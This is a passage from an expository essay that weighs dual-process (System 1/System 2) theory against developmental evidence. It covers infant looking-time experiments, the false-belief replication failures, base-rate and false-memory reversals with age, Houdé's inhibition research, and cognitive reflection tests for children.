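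De Neys makes the bolder claim that settling whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind wouldn't matter to psychologists, because it wouldn't help explain how thinking works. Knowing that they do wouldn't show when people start to deliberate, or why some people's first answers are right. Dewey proposed recasting the debate in terms of cognitive models, and De Neys defended his doubts in a reply, *Analytic Engagement and the Perils of Reframing* (2021).

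De Neys seems right that the number of systems doesn't matter in itself, but it does matter what the processes are. Repeating what was rewarded and planning with a model of the world lead to opposite choices after a rare transition, whether psychologists call them two systems or two of the many things one system can do.

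## Studies of where infants look

Infants can't respond by a deadline or memorize a pattern of dots on request, so the experiments psychologists run on adults would not work with them. Researchers instead measure where infants spontaneously look and for how long. From these measurements, they have credited infants with knowledge of objects, number, probability and other people's beliefs. Much of this resembles reasoning, but infants have little working memory and almost no practice at anything, so it isn't obvious whether System 1 or System 2 could produce it.

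### The looking-time method

In a typical experiment, an infant watches an event repeatedly, either a fixed number of times or until she looks at it much less than at first (habituation). She then sees two new events. One fits what the researchers think infants expect, and the other violates that expectation. For example, a ball that used to roll along one platform now either rolls along a new platform or rolls off the end and hovers. A trial usually ends when the infant looks away for about two seconds. If infants look longer at the hovering ball, the researchers infer that the infants expected it to fall. Psychologists call this the violation-of-expectation method.

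Karen Wynn used it in 1992 to ask whether five-month-olds can add. She told Education Week (1992) that the babies faced a display rather like a puppet stage. The addition events went as follows:

1. A hand puts a Mickey Mouse doll on the stage.
2. A screen hides the doll.
3. The hand brings in a second doll and leaves it behind the screen.
4. The screen drops and shows either two dolls, which is correct, or only one.

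Another group saw a subtraction, in which two dolls began on the stage and the hand took one away from behind the screen. Infants looked longer at one doll after the addition and at two dolls after the subtraction. Wynn needed both groups because infants who simply preferred more dolls would have looked longer at two dolls every time. In a further experiment, infants who had seen one doll added to another looked longer at three dolls than at two, so they seemed to expect exactly two. Wynn concluded that humans are born with arithmetical abilities.

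Wynn's original evidence was thin, with 32 infants in the first experiment and 16 in the second. Replication Index's *Baby Einstein* (2019) notes that both results only just reached significance (p = .046 and .047) and that the second comes from a one-tailed test. The usual two-tailed test would give about .09. Christodoulou, Lac and Moore's *Babies and Math* (2017) pooled 12 later studies with 550 infants and found that infants looked longer at the wrong answer, by about a third of a standard deviation. They think journals have probably favoured positive results to a moderate extent, but that the effect would survive a correction. Replication Index doubts such averages because this favouritism inflates them. The effect is probably real but smaller than the published figure.

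Even a reliable effect doesn't show that infants add. In both of Wynn's main groups, the wrong answer was also the display the infants had seen just before the screen hid it, and babies sometimes prefer a display they have seen a few times. Researchers who tried to rule this out by showing infants extra displays beforehand got mixed results, though Christodoulou and colleagues judge that familiarity alone can't explain the effect. Familiarity can't explain the preference for three dolls over two, because the infants had seen neither display before. But a preference for more dolls could, so the two preferences together can account for all of Wynn's results. In *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants*, a commentary on whether the evidence has a fatal flaw, Carey (2002) still called Wynn's finding well known and often replicated.

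Infants may also be tracking how much stuff there is. Science News' *Numbers in Mind* describes a version by Lisa Feigenson, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke in which six-month-olds saw one small Lego toy join another behind a screen. They showed little interest when the screen revealed one large toy, which was the wrong number but had the same total area as two small ones. They looked longer at two large toys, which were the right number but had double the area.

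Before that experiment, Spelke (2000) had argued that infants represent number, citing an experiment in which an Elmo puppet turned into an Ernie puppet behind the screen without changing the result. That rules out colour and detailed shape as explanations, but it doesn't rule out area if the puppets are about the same size. She also cited an experiment that used a turntable to make the objects' locations unpredictable. But Christodoulou and colleagues report that the turntable experiment worked only for subtraction, where a baby who just prefers more dolls would also look longer at the wrong answer.

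A third possibility is that infants open a separate mental record, or "object file", for each doll and then compare these records with what they see on the stage. This would need no arithmetic, and it would explain why, in an experiment that Christodoulou and colleagues describe, infants succeeded when they saw the first object on the stage before the screen hid it, but not when both objects went behind a screen that was already there.

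It would also explain a limit on how many objects infants can track. Spelke reports that infants crawl towards a box with three cookies rather than a box with two, but don't prefer eight cookies to four. Wang and Kibbe (2024) pooled 22 experiments with 367 infants aged 10 to 20 months and found strong support for such a limit, and moderate support for success with fewer than four objects. A store this small seems very similar to working memory, which Evans treats as the mark of System 2, although a five-month-old who loses track of a doll is not thought to have failed to deliberate.

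### Surprise or novelty

The broadest objection to the method is that infants may look longer at anything that looks new to them. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested this on 76 published and unpublished studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. The studies covered infants' understanding of objects and of people's actions. For each study, they calculated two differences:

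novelty effect = looking at the expected event − looking at the last familiar event
surprise effect = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event

Infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at a new but unsurprising event than at a familiar one (the novelty effect), and 2.1 seconds longer at a surprising event than at the new but unsurprising one (the surprise effect). The effects were about equal in size, but the novelty effect was larger in studies that had habituated the infants thoroughly, while the surprise effect was smaller in studies with older infants. If infants responded to surprising events only because they looked new, the same factors should have changed both effects.

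This is the best evidence that looking time measures more than visual novelty. The surprise effect of 2.1 seconds may be an overestimate, because one test found signs of publication bias, though another found none.

Infants may keep looking because they have detected something wrong or because they want to find out how it happened. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* lists this among the open questions. Looking time can also miss a distinction that infants make. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, showed six-month-olds either a new object or an object that the experimenters had secretly swapped for another. Both made the infants look longer, but only the secret swap made them look more at other people, which is called "social looking".

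### Core knowledge

Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, explains results like these by at least six systems of core knowledge, which represent places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Each system operates whenever a person attends to something of the kind it represents, without the person being aware of how it works, and it changes little throughout life. Spelke places the systems in "a middle ground between perception and belief". They are fast, automatic and present at birth, as perception is, but like beliefs they concern things nobody can see, such as the solidity of an object that nothing has touched or the intention behind an action.

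In an experiment by Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke, four-month-olds saw a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. When the two visible ends moved back and forth together, the infants treated them as one connected rod, and so looked longer when the block was removed to reveal two short pieces. When the rod was still, they looked equally at one long rod and two pieces, even though the ends had the alignment and matching colour that adults use to see a single rod. The infants seemed to apply a more abstract principle, that parts which move together through space belong to one object.

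The two-column list from dual-process theory has no good place for such systems:

| Property | Core knowledge, on Spelke's account | Column it matches |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Automatically | System 1 |
| Awareness | Unconscious | System 1 |
| Evolution | Ancient, shared with other animals | System 1 |
| Content | Abstract | System 2 |
| Capacity | About three objects at a time | System 2 |

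Evans and Stanovich define Type 1 broadly enough to include core knowledge, but the category also includes skills such as reading, which become automatic only through practice. This grouping is odd for developmental psychologists because it combines abilities that children start with and abilities they must work hard to acquire.

The word "unconscious" also fits the system only partly. In 2000, Spelke wrote that adults are consciously aware of the object representations the system builds, but not of how it builds them. Melnikoff and Bargh criticized the two-system distinction because of this sort of mixture of conscious and unconscious features.

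Commentators on Spelke's book doubt that core knowledge is a distinct kind of cognition. Spelke argues that its properties go together, so an ancient, abstract system with some of them probably has them all. Dual-process theorists made a similar claim, and Spelke's faces the same sort of counterexample. Month-old infants, like chinchillas, hear a sharp boundary between similar speech sounds. Babies also pick up rules such as "the first and last syllables match" and learn that words refer to things. These abilities are early, automatic and abstract, and infants share them with other animals, but they aren't on Spelke's list of core knowledge systems.

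Spelke could reply by making the list longer, but she would then have to give up the claim that core systems deal only with a few basic kinds of thing, which is most of what distinguishes them from other early abilities. The commentators add that the number system isn't very isolated. Among the Tsimane' people of Bolivia, adults who have learned to count pay more attention to number than those who haven't.

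Other commentators dispute that the systems are innate, because most of the evidence comes from infants with months of experience. Newborns and newly hatched chicks show some of the abilities with objects, but nobody can yet test newborns fairly on most of the other abilities.

Spelke holds that core knowledge systems are sealed off from conscious thought, yet give rise to the concepts and beliefs that people think with. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill, in a lecture called *Inferential Isolation Is a Barrier to Understanding Cognitive Development*, calls the gap between these two claims a problem. If a child can't use the outputs of a sealed-off system as premises, it isn't clear how she learns from them. Any theory in which System 2 develops out of System 1 needs to explain how such learning is possible.

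### Samples, chances and elimination

Some experimenters credit infants with something closer to inference. Fei Xu and Vashti Garcia (2008) showed eight-month-olds a person drawing five ping-pong balls from a large box without looking. Some infants saw a sample of four red balls and one white, and others saw one red and four white. When the box turned out to hold mostly red balls, infants looked longer at the mostly white sample. Suppose that nine balls in ten were red. The chance of drawing each sample would then be about

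four red, one white: 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.33
one red, four white: 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00045

so the likely sample would be about 700 times as probable as the other.

Infants might look longer simply because the colours of the sample and the box don't match. To test this, Xu and Garcia had the person take the balls from her pocket instead of the box. The difference in looking disappeared, so the infants took into account where the sample came from. They may still have used a rough rule, such as "a sample should look like its source", and Xu and Garcia leave open whether infants use such a rule or principles of probability. The rule would work well here, but it resembles the one that leads adults to guess that someone who sounds like an engineer must be one. The psychologist Olivier Houdé has emphasized the paradox that infants seem to reason better than older children.

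Ernő Téglás and colleagues (2011) tested more precise expectations. Twelve-month-olds watched coloured objects of two kinds, one more numerous than the other, bounce around in a container with one opening. A screen then hid the container, and after a delay of up to two seconds one object came out. After a very short delay, an object near the opening is the most likely to emerge, whatever its kind. After a longer delay, the objects have had time to move, and an object of the more common kind is more likely. Infants' looking times followed this change. They also fitted the predictions of a mathematical model that calculates the probability of each outcome on the assumption that objects move continuously.

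A good fit shows that infants are sensitive to both distance and number, and that they combine them sensibly. It doesn't show that they calculate probabilities. A baby could imagine one way the objects might move and look longer when something else happens. If babies did this many times over, their average looking times would match the probabilities although no baby had worked any out. (Psychologists argue about the same thing in preschoolers who learn what causes what.)

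Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) studied logical reasoning in 12- and 19-month-olds. They showed the infants animations of two objects whose top halves looked the same. A cup scooped up one of the objects behind a screen, so that only its top showed above the rim. The other object then came into view, so an infant could work out by elimination what was in the cup. Infants of both ages looked longer when the cup turned out to hold the wrong object.

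Reasoning by elimination takes the form "A or B; not A; therefore B". Brian Leahy and Susan Carey (2020) argue that young children who appear to consider two possibilities may instead settle on one and treat it as fact. In this experiment, an infant could guess that the cup held the snake, see the snake somewhere else, and change her guess to the other object without ever thinking "A or B".

### Effort, awareness and automaticity

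Looking time can't show whether these inferences are System 1 processes, because it doesn't measure how much effort an inference took, whether the infant was aware of making it, or whether she could have stopped it. With adults, researchers can ask about awareness, tell people to suppress a response, or give them letters to remember while they reason. No equivalent tests exist for five-month-olds, so psychologists who describe infants' knowledge as automatic are relying on other evidence or assuming that babies are too young to deliberate.

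Spelke's other evidence includes studies of adults. In a task by Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm, people see eight identical circles, a few of which flash. All the circles then move about, and people have to keep track of the ones that flashed. Adults resemble infants in several ways on this task. They can follow an object that passes behind something but not one that shrinks to nothing, and they can keep track of objects that change colour or shape. They also fail to track the two ends of a barbell as separate objects.

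These similarities suggest that infants and adults use the same system. But adults find the task easy with one or two circles, harder with three or four, and nearly impossible with more. If this is the system babies use to keep track of Mickey Mouse dolls, it is limited in the way controlled processes are.

Pupil size is one possible measure of effort in infants. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues found that infants' pupils widened when they could work out what was in a cup, and that adults' pupils widened similarly. Kahneman treats wider pupils as a sign of effort in adults, and by that standard the infants were using System 2. But pupils also widen when people are interested or surprised, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

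### Beliefs: looking and speaking disagree

Psychologists have used the distinction most to explain how children understand beliefs. In the classic spoken test, published by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. His mother then moves it to another cupboard, and the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for it. Children usually pass at about four. Younger children tend to say that he will look where the chocolate is.

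In a study by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005), 15-month-olds watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box while she couldn't see it. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box that now held the toy than when she reached into the one where she had left it, as if they expected her to act on her false belief.

Victoria Southgate and colleagues (2007) found that before a person acted, two-year-olds looked toward the place where she wrongly believed an object to be. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022), toddlers preferred characters who meant to help, even when a false belief made their help useless.

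A child who can anticipate a mistaken person's action at 15 months may still give the wrong answer to a question about it at three. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two ways of tracking beliefs. A fast one develops early and makes few demands on working memory, but it is inflexible. A slow one develops later, with language and executive function. In their account, the fast system controls where people look, and the slow one controls what they say. The distinction between fast and slow thinking has some use for developmental psychologists here, because it explains why tracking a child's gaze and asking the child a question give different results.

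Apperly and Butterfill also predict what the fast system can't do. On their account, it doesn't represent beliefs as such. It records where a person last encountered an object. That is enough to predict that Maxi will go to the first cupboard, but not to predict what someone will do when they are mistaken about what an object is. Butterfill's *Dual-Process Theory of Cognitive Development* calls such a failure a signature limit, meaning a mistake characteristic of one system. Adults should still have the fast system, so their looking should show the same limit.

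Jason Low and Joseph Watts (2013) tested the two-process account with a toy that was blue on one side and red on the other. Someone sees a blue toy go into a box. The toy turns round out of her sight, and she then sees a red toy move from that box to another. She will think that there are two toys and look for the blue one in the first box, which is empty. When a person was wrong about where an object was, three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults all looked to the place where she would search before she did. When she was wrong about what the object was, none of the groups did, although spoken predictions improved with age and adults could say what she would do. This is much better evidence for two processes than the original disagreement between children's looking and their answers, because if there were a single process and speaking were harder than looking, adults would not answer correctly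 but look in the wrong place.

Other results don't fit the two-system account. Rose Scott and Baillargeon have reported that 18-month-olds' looking does reflect a false belief about an object's identity. In an experiment by Dana Schneider and colleagues (2012), adults' eye movements showed signs of belief tracking when they had nothing else to do, but not when a second task used executive resources, which the fast system was not supposed to need.

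Butterfill also asks how a fast process could prolong a baby's look by 10 to 20 seconds, the difference he estimates that experiments on infants typically report. Kunin and colleagues found a much smaller average difference, about two seconds, but that is still long enough for some slow thinking. Butterfill suggests that the fast process produces a feeling that something is odd and that this feeling prolongs the look. It would resemble Ackerman and Thompson's feeling of rightness in adults.

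### Replications

Much of the evidence that toddlers track false beliefs has not held up well. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* repeated the original experiment with 160 infants aged 25 months and found no sign that they used other people's beliefs to anticipate their actions. The method itself seems to have failed, because even in a practice trial that involved no false belief, only 54 percent of the infants looked ahead to the correct one of two windows.

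*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reviews a longer series of mixed results. In some replications, children looked ahead correctly when the person's belief was true, but looked at random when it was false. Those children may understand that a person who didn't see an object move doesn't know where it is, without understanding that she has a mistaken belief about its location. Critics of the original experiments have also suggested that infants associate people with places, or learn rules about behaviour, such as that people search for a thing where they last saw it.

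ManyBabies, an international collaboration that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories at once, started with the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

Participants watched a cartoon in which a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel with two exits, each leading to a box. The mouse hides in one box, then moves to the other. In one version the bear sees all this, and in the other it is away and sees neither hiding place. The bear then enters the tunnel, and for four seconds the researchers record which exit people look at. Someone who takes account of what the bear knows should look more at the mouse's exit when the bear has seen the mouse hide. The researchers' statistical model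 gives roughly these shares of looking time for that exit:

| | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults did what the researchers predicted. Toddlers did the opposite, looking more at the mouse's exit when the bear was ignorant.

In the practice trials, the toddlers reliably looked ahead to the exit where the bear would emerge, so they understood the chase. But they may have found it hard to follow both animals. While the mouse was changing boxes, toddlers mostly watched the mouse, and adults looked back and forth between it and the bear about twice as often as toddlers did. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues note that they designed the cartoon to suit a later experiment on false beliefs, and that a simpler one might have suited toddlers better. The failure therefore doesn't prove that toddlers can't tell knowledge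 from ignorance.

The result is still awkward for the two-system account. In Butterfill's version, fast processes change little with age and control where people look in anticipation, so toddlers and adults should have looked in similar places, but they didn't. The toddlers seem to have had trouble with attention, and the fast process was supposed to need very little of it. The adults may not have succeeded through a fast process either, because four seconds is longer than the deadline in a typical two-response experiment and probably leaves time to think about what the bear knows.

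In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) conclude from ten years of ManyBabies projects that some findings replicate well and others don't, and that the methods have limitations that testing more babies can't fix.

### Whether there is still a disagreement to explain

If toddlers' eyes don't track false beliefs, the gap between looking and speaking that two systems are meant to explain may be much smaller. Spoken tests may also underestimate three-year-olds, which would narrow the gap further. In the usual test, an adult who knows where an object is talks with the child about someone who doesn't, which may be confusing. In *Three-year-old children understand the false beliefs of their partner* (Köymen, Green and colleagues, 2026), 84 three-year-olds decided together with a partner which box held a toy. Children told their partner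 where the toy was, and gave reasons, more often when she had a false belief than a true one.

Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) propose that young children first acquire a practical understanding of beliefs, which lets them interact well with someone who is mistaken. On this account, children learn at preschool age to reflect on the mistaken person's view and compare it with their own. This account also has two stages, but they differ in the kind of understanding rather than in the speed or effort of a process. It fits Köymen's result well, since helping a mistaken partner is a practical matter, unlike predicting what Maxi will do.

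Children's understanding of objects may now be the better evidence for a fast and a slow process. From about three months, infants look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another. Yet children of two and a half or three often search in the wrong place for a ball that has rolled behind a screen and stopped against a wall. Butterfill points out that in some tasks children search correctly when their looking shows no knowledge, so the difference cannot be explained simply by looking being a more sensitive measure. He also cites an experiment in which two-year-olds looked ahead to the right place and then searched in the wrong one, which suggests that the need to make a prediction when searching does not fully explain the difference either.

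## Reasoning errors at different ages

In the simplest version of dual-process theory, System 1 causes reasoning errors and System 2 corrects them. System 1 is in place early, while System 2 depends on working memory and executive function, which keep improving into adolescence. If this version is right, errors should become steadily rarer with age.

Some evidence fits the distinction between two systems. In *Analytic and Heuristic Processing Influences on Adolescent Reasoning and Decision-Making*, Klaczynski (2001) gave problems from research on adult biases, including Wason's four-card task, to 66 adolescents with an average age of 12 and 76 with an average age of 16. The older group gave more answers that were correct by the usual standards, although both groups fell well short of them. Adolescents who answered some problems correctly tended to answer others correctly, and those who made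 typical mistakes on some tended to make them on others. These two tendencies were largely independent, and the tendency to answer correctly was more clearly linked to age and intelligence. So the older adolescents' better reasoning was not just a matter of making fewer typical mistakes. Klaczynski took the pattern as a sign of two systems, though it could also come from two abilities within one system.

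Other studies contradict the prediction, because some errors become more common as children grow up.

### Stereotypes and numbers

Suppose 15 children in a class join the chess club and five join the drama club. Mia, who joined one of them, loves dressing up and performing. Which club did she join? The numbers, called base rates, suggest chess, while the description suggests drama. Researchers usually count "drama" as the error.

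Jacobs and Potenza (1991), in *The Use of judgement heuristics to make social and object decisions*, compared children with average ages of about 7, 9 and 11 with college students. According to Klaczynski, older participants relied more on statistics than younger ones on problems about objects such as bicycles. On problems about people, which had the same logical structure, older participants relied less on statistics and more on how well the person fitted a type. A general improvement in System 2 can't explain both trends.

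The change may start before school. Samantha Gualtieri and Stephanie Denison ran two experiments with 288 children to test whether they used numerical information, social information or both. According to The Swaddle's *the younger kids are the more they consider their decisions*, 45 percent of four-year-olds used only social information, compared with 70 percent of five-year-olds and 95 percent of six-year-olds. The younger children were more likely to use both. Yet inhibition improves greatly between the ages of three and five, so children were ignoring the numbers more often just as they were getting better at controlling their responses.

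Klaczynski lists several other errors that become more common under certain conditions. Older children are more likely to rate the chance that two things are both true as higher than the chance that one of them is true, which is impossible. They are also more likely to conclude that if A is a friend of B and B is a friend of C, then A and C are friends.

It isn't always clear that the older children are reasoning worse. Suppose that Mia's description fits four of the five children in the drama club but only three of the 15 in the chess club. Of the seven children it fits, four are in the drama club, so "drama" is the better answer. A child who knows that the description is more typical of drama club members should give it more weight than a child who doesn't. Whether the older children's answer is an error therefore depends on how accurate the stereotype is, and problems of this kind usually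 don't include that information.

### Whether a missing stereotype saves the theory

Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak defended dual-process theory against such findings in 2011. *Dual-process theories and cognitive development* (Barrouillet, 2011) summarises their argument. They called applying the theory to development a "deceptively complex endeavor" and rejected two predictions that developmental psychologists often draw from it: that Type 2 processing gradually replaces Type 1, and that answers become more correct with age. Type 1 processing also grows, because it includes whatever people have learned so well that it has become automatic.

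On this view, a child who has never learned a stereotype has nothing to override. She may avoid an adult's mistake because the wrong answer doesn't occur to her. The chance of an error is then

chance that the stereotype comes to mind × (1 − chance of overriding it)

and both chances rise with age. With some invented figures:

| | Age 5 | Age 8 | Age 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype comes to mind | 20% | 80% | 90% |
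| Child overrides it, if it does | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Errors | 18% | 56% | 27% |

Errors rise and then fall, although control improves throughout. With other figures, they could rise or fall at every age.

This saves the theory from refutation, but if psychologists infer the first row from the errors themselves, no result could count against the theory. They need to measure children's knowledge of the stereotype separately. Felmban and Klaczynski (2017) did something close to this in *Adolescents' base rate judgments, metastrategic understanding, and stereotype endorsement*. They gave children and adolescents problems in which base rates conflicted with either an anecdote or a stereotype familiar to adolescents, and asked how far the participants endorsed the stereotypes. With age, correct answers became more common on the anecdote problems and less common on the stereotype problems. Endorsement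 of the stereotypes statistically accounted for the decline.

That is reasonable support for the defence, but it is correlational, and endorsing a stereotype isn't the same as knowing it. A stronger test would teach young children a new stereotype and check whether their answers got worse.

The defence also has a gap, because it explains why a young child doesn't give the stereotyped answer but not why she gives the correct one. If using base rates requires System 2, a six-year-old who lacks the stereotype should be guessing. Perhaps using the numbers is easy when nothing competes with them. After all, eight-month-old infants look longer when a sample doesn't match the box it came from. But in that case the base-rate answer doesn't depend on deliberation, and exclusivity is false for these problems. A missing stereotype also doesn't explain Gualtieri and Denison's results very well, because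 many four-year-olds used both the social information and the numbers.

With this defence, psychologists can predict the trend once they know which stereotypes children have learned, but most of the prediction comes from measuring that knowledge. The distinction between the two systems adds only the claim that overriding a stereotype takes effort and becomes easier with age.

### False memories and fuzzy-trace theory

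Another error that becomes more common with age is falsely remembering words. In the Deese–Roediger–McDermott task, people study a list of related words, such as "sick", "nurse" and "medicine". They later say whether certain words were on the list, including an unlisted word that fits the theme, such as "doctor". Adults often say it was on the list. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* cites a rate of 81 percent in one experiment, and notes that people often feel they can recall the missing word being presented.

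In some memory tasks, younger children form fewer false memories than older children or adults. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, a review, describes an experiment in which 11-year-olds had more false memories than six-year-olds, whether they were tested immediately or two to three days later. Researchers call such trends developmental reversals and have found them in other memory tasks. *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* mentions a study in which adults identified an innocent bystander more often than children did. The same paper notes that very little research has examined developmental reversals in false memories implanted by someone else's false information, which are especially relevant to courts.

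Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna explain the reversals with fuzzy-trace theory. In this theory, people store an experience as both a verbatim trace, which keeps the exact details, and a gist trace, which keeps the meaning. After reading the list, an adult has a strong gist, such as "medical words", and "doctor" matches it. A six-year-old who doesn't connect the words has little gist, so she is less likely to misremember "doctor" as being on the list.

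The theory also covers decisions. Consider two invented offers:

- You have no prizes. Take one prize for certain, or spin a wheel with an even chance of winning two prizes or none.
- You have two prizes. Give up one for certain, or spin a wheel with an even chance of losing both or neither.

In both the gain offer and the loss offer, the certain option leaves you with one prize and the wheel leaves you with one on average, so someone who works with the exact numbers has no reason to treat the offers differently. But the gist of the gain offer is "get something, or maybe get nothing", which favours the certain option, and the gist of the loss offer is "lose something, or maybe lose nothing", which favours the wheel. Changing one's choice with the wording is called a framing effect. According to Barrouillet, Reyna and Brainerd found that this effect grows with age. Barrouillet adds that people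 with autism, who have difficulty with gist, are less susceptible to it.

Fuzzy-trace theory distinguishes slow, conscious thinking from fast, unconscious thinking, so it is a dual-process theory, but it treats the fast kind, intuition, as more advanced. Both kinds develop in childhood, and adults come to prefer the simplest gist that will do, even though they can reason more exactly than children. Reyna and Brainerd argue that this preference often protects adults. An adolescent may reason that a dare is worth taking because the chance of serious injury is small, while an adult thinks "I could be badly hurt" and refuses.

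If Reyna and Brainerd are right, System 1 changes as people develop, not just System 2. Stanovich and colleagues could agree, since they already include learned knowledge in Type 1 processing. The two groups still disagree about why adults make framing errors. Stanovich attributes these errors to a failure to override an intuition, while Reyna and Brainerd argue that adults usually reason by gist because it works. An experiment that got adults to think harder could help decide between these explanations, since on Stanovich's account the framing effect should shrink whether or not the extra thought is about the exact numbers.

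### Houdé's paradox

Olivier Houdé starts from the opposite puzzle, in which children fail at something they seemed to understand when they were younger. His main example is a task by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that children pass through a series of stages on the way to logical thought. The task is called number conservation:

1. A child sees two rows with the same number of tokens, equally spaced, and agrees that they have the same number.
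2. The experimenter spreads out the tokens in one row, so that it becomes longer.
3. The experimenter asks whether the rows still have the same number.

When two rows have the same number of objects but one is more spread out, children under six or seven usually say that the longer row has more. Piaget concluded that they don't yet have a logical concept of number. But Rochel Gelman found in 1972 that three- and four-year-olds are surprised when someone adds items to a set or takes them away, but not when someone only spreads them out. *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* (Houdé and Borst, 2014) also cites Wynn's experiments on infants, which are weaker evidence of an early concept of number because the infants may have been keeping track of dolls without adding them.

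In Houdé's explanation, children fail the task because they have since learned a shortcut, "longer means more". It is usually right. In a counting book, one giraffe, two hippopotamuses and three crocodiles take up more and more of the page. The child knows that spreading out tokens doesn't create new ones, but she can't yet suppress the shortcut. What develops is inhibition, which depends on the prefrontal cortex, one of the last parts of the brain to mature. Houdé counts inhibition as a third system, alongside the fast shortcuts and the slow logical procedures. (De Neys objects that a third system couldn't detect a conflict until System 2 had already produced an answer.)

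If children solve the conservation task by suppressing the shortcut, they should find it harder to use the shortcut immediately afterwards. Houdé and Guichart tested this in 2001 with pairs of questions:

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Test pair | Rows of equal number but different length, so "longer means more" is wrong | The longer row does have more, so "longer means more" is right |
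| Control pair | Rows laid out so that length is no guide and the child has to count | The longer row does have more, so "longer means more" is right |

Both pairs end with the same kind of question, but children took longer to answer it in the test pair. This slowdown, called negative priming, suggests that the children had just suppressed the shortcut and needed extra time to reactivate it.

Houdé's group has found the same effect on other problems. One is Piaget's class inclusion task, in which a child sees ten daisies and two roses and has to say whether there are more daisies or more flowers. Another is an arithmetic problem in which Bill has 20 marbles, five more than John. The word "more" suggests adding, but John has 15. On both tasks, even adults showed negative priming. In *Inhibitory control in number-conservation and class-inclusion tasks*, ten-year-olds answered conservation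 questions faster just after class inclusion questions, and vice versa. Houdé's theory predicts this if both tasks rely on the same general ability to inhibit.

Negative priming is good evidence that people who succeed at these tasks have a shortcut to suppress. It is weaker evidence about why some children fail. They may have weak inhibition, or they may not understand number well enough to replace the shortcut with a better answer. The slowdown could also come from caution, since a child who has just met a trick question with two rows of unequal length may be more careful with the next one that looks like it.

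### Inhibition or understanding

*Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain* (Houdé and Borst, 2015) reports a brain-imaging study of 60 children aged 5 to 10. Those who could solve conservation problems used the right inferior frontal gyrus, a region associated with inhibition, while solving them, along with regions associated with number. A second study, *Number Conservation is Related to Children’s Prefrontal Inhibitory Control* (Poirel, Borst and colleagues, 2012), compared brain activity during the task with children's scores on an animal version of the Stroop test. Children with better inhibition showed more activity in the frontal region. But the children who passed the conservation task were seven or older, and they differ from five-year-olds in many ways besides inhibition.

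Training experiments can come closer to identifying the cause of an error. Houdé and colleagues asked adults to break a rule about pairs of shapes: if the left-hand shape isn't a red square, the right-hand one must be a yellow circle. Most put a red square to the left of a yellow circle, matching the shapes in the rule. One correct answer is a blue diamond to the left of a green square. Some participants then practised resisting matching on Wason's card task, while others learned the task's logic. Only those who had practised resisting matching overcame the error on the original problem.

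The results suggest that the participants already knew enough logic but failed to apply it. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, though, because only the inhibition training included emotional warnings about the error. The warnings might have worked by giving participants the knowledge that the obvious answer was wrong. The follow-up brain-imaging study had only eight participants.

In *Respective contributions of inhibition and knowledge levels in class inclusion development*, Perret, Paour and Blaye tested how well children understood class inclusion. Some could get the right answer by looking at the objects, while others grasped that there *must* be at least as many flowers as daisies. Perret, Paour and Blaye then used negative priming to measure inhibition in the same children, and found that those who grasped the necessity needed less inhibition.

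Houdé and Borst also found that negative priming on class inclusion was weaker in adults than in ten-year-olds, and concluded that inhibition becomes more efficient with age. Perret and colleagues' result suggests that adults may instead have less to inhibit, because someone who fully understands the question isn't much tempted by the wrong answer. Houdé and Borst do say that better inhibition alone is probably not enough for conceptual development.

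### Tests of reflection for children

The best evidence for the simple prediction comes from tests designed to measure whether children reflect. Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test is too mathematical for most of them, so Andrew Young and Andrew Shtulman (2020) wrote a version with nine brainteasers for children aged 5 to 12. One question is "What do cows drink?" Many children say milk, but the answer is water. Another asks for the name of the third daughter of Emily's father, whose first two daughters are called Monday and Tuesday. (It is Emily.)

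*The development of cognitive reflection* (Shtulman and Young, 2023) gives typical scores of one to three at age 5, two to four at age 9, three to five at age 12, and seven to nine among adults. When children get a question wrong, they usually give the tempting answer, so they are rarely just confused.

Children with higher scores on the test were also better at judging arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and more likely to prefer a 1 in 10 chance of winning to a 9 in 100 chance and to trust statistics over anecdotes. Taken together, these correlations held after Shtulman and Young controlled for age, and a study in several regions of China found the same pattern. Scores generally predicted how well children understood living things and the equals sign better than either age or standard tests of executive function did.

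In another of their experiments, children judged statements such as "tulips are alive" before and after a short lesson on what living things have in common. Children with higher reflection scores improved more. This is more informative than a correlation at a single point in time, because all the children received the same lesson. However, children who already knew more biology may have learned more from the lesson and also done better on the brainteasers.

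Several brainteasers depend on knowledge. One asks what hatches from a butterfly egg. A five-year-old who says "a baby butterfly" may have failed to stop and think, or may never have heard that caterpillars turn into butterflies, in which case reflection would not help. The test may also measure how well children follow odd wording, as when a farmer has five sheep and "all but three run away".

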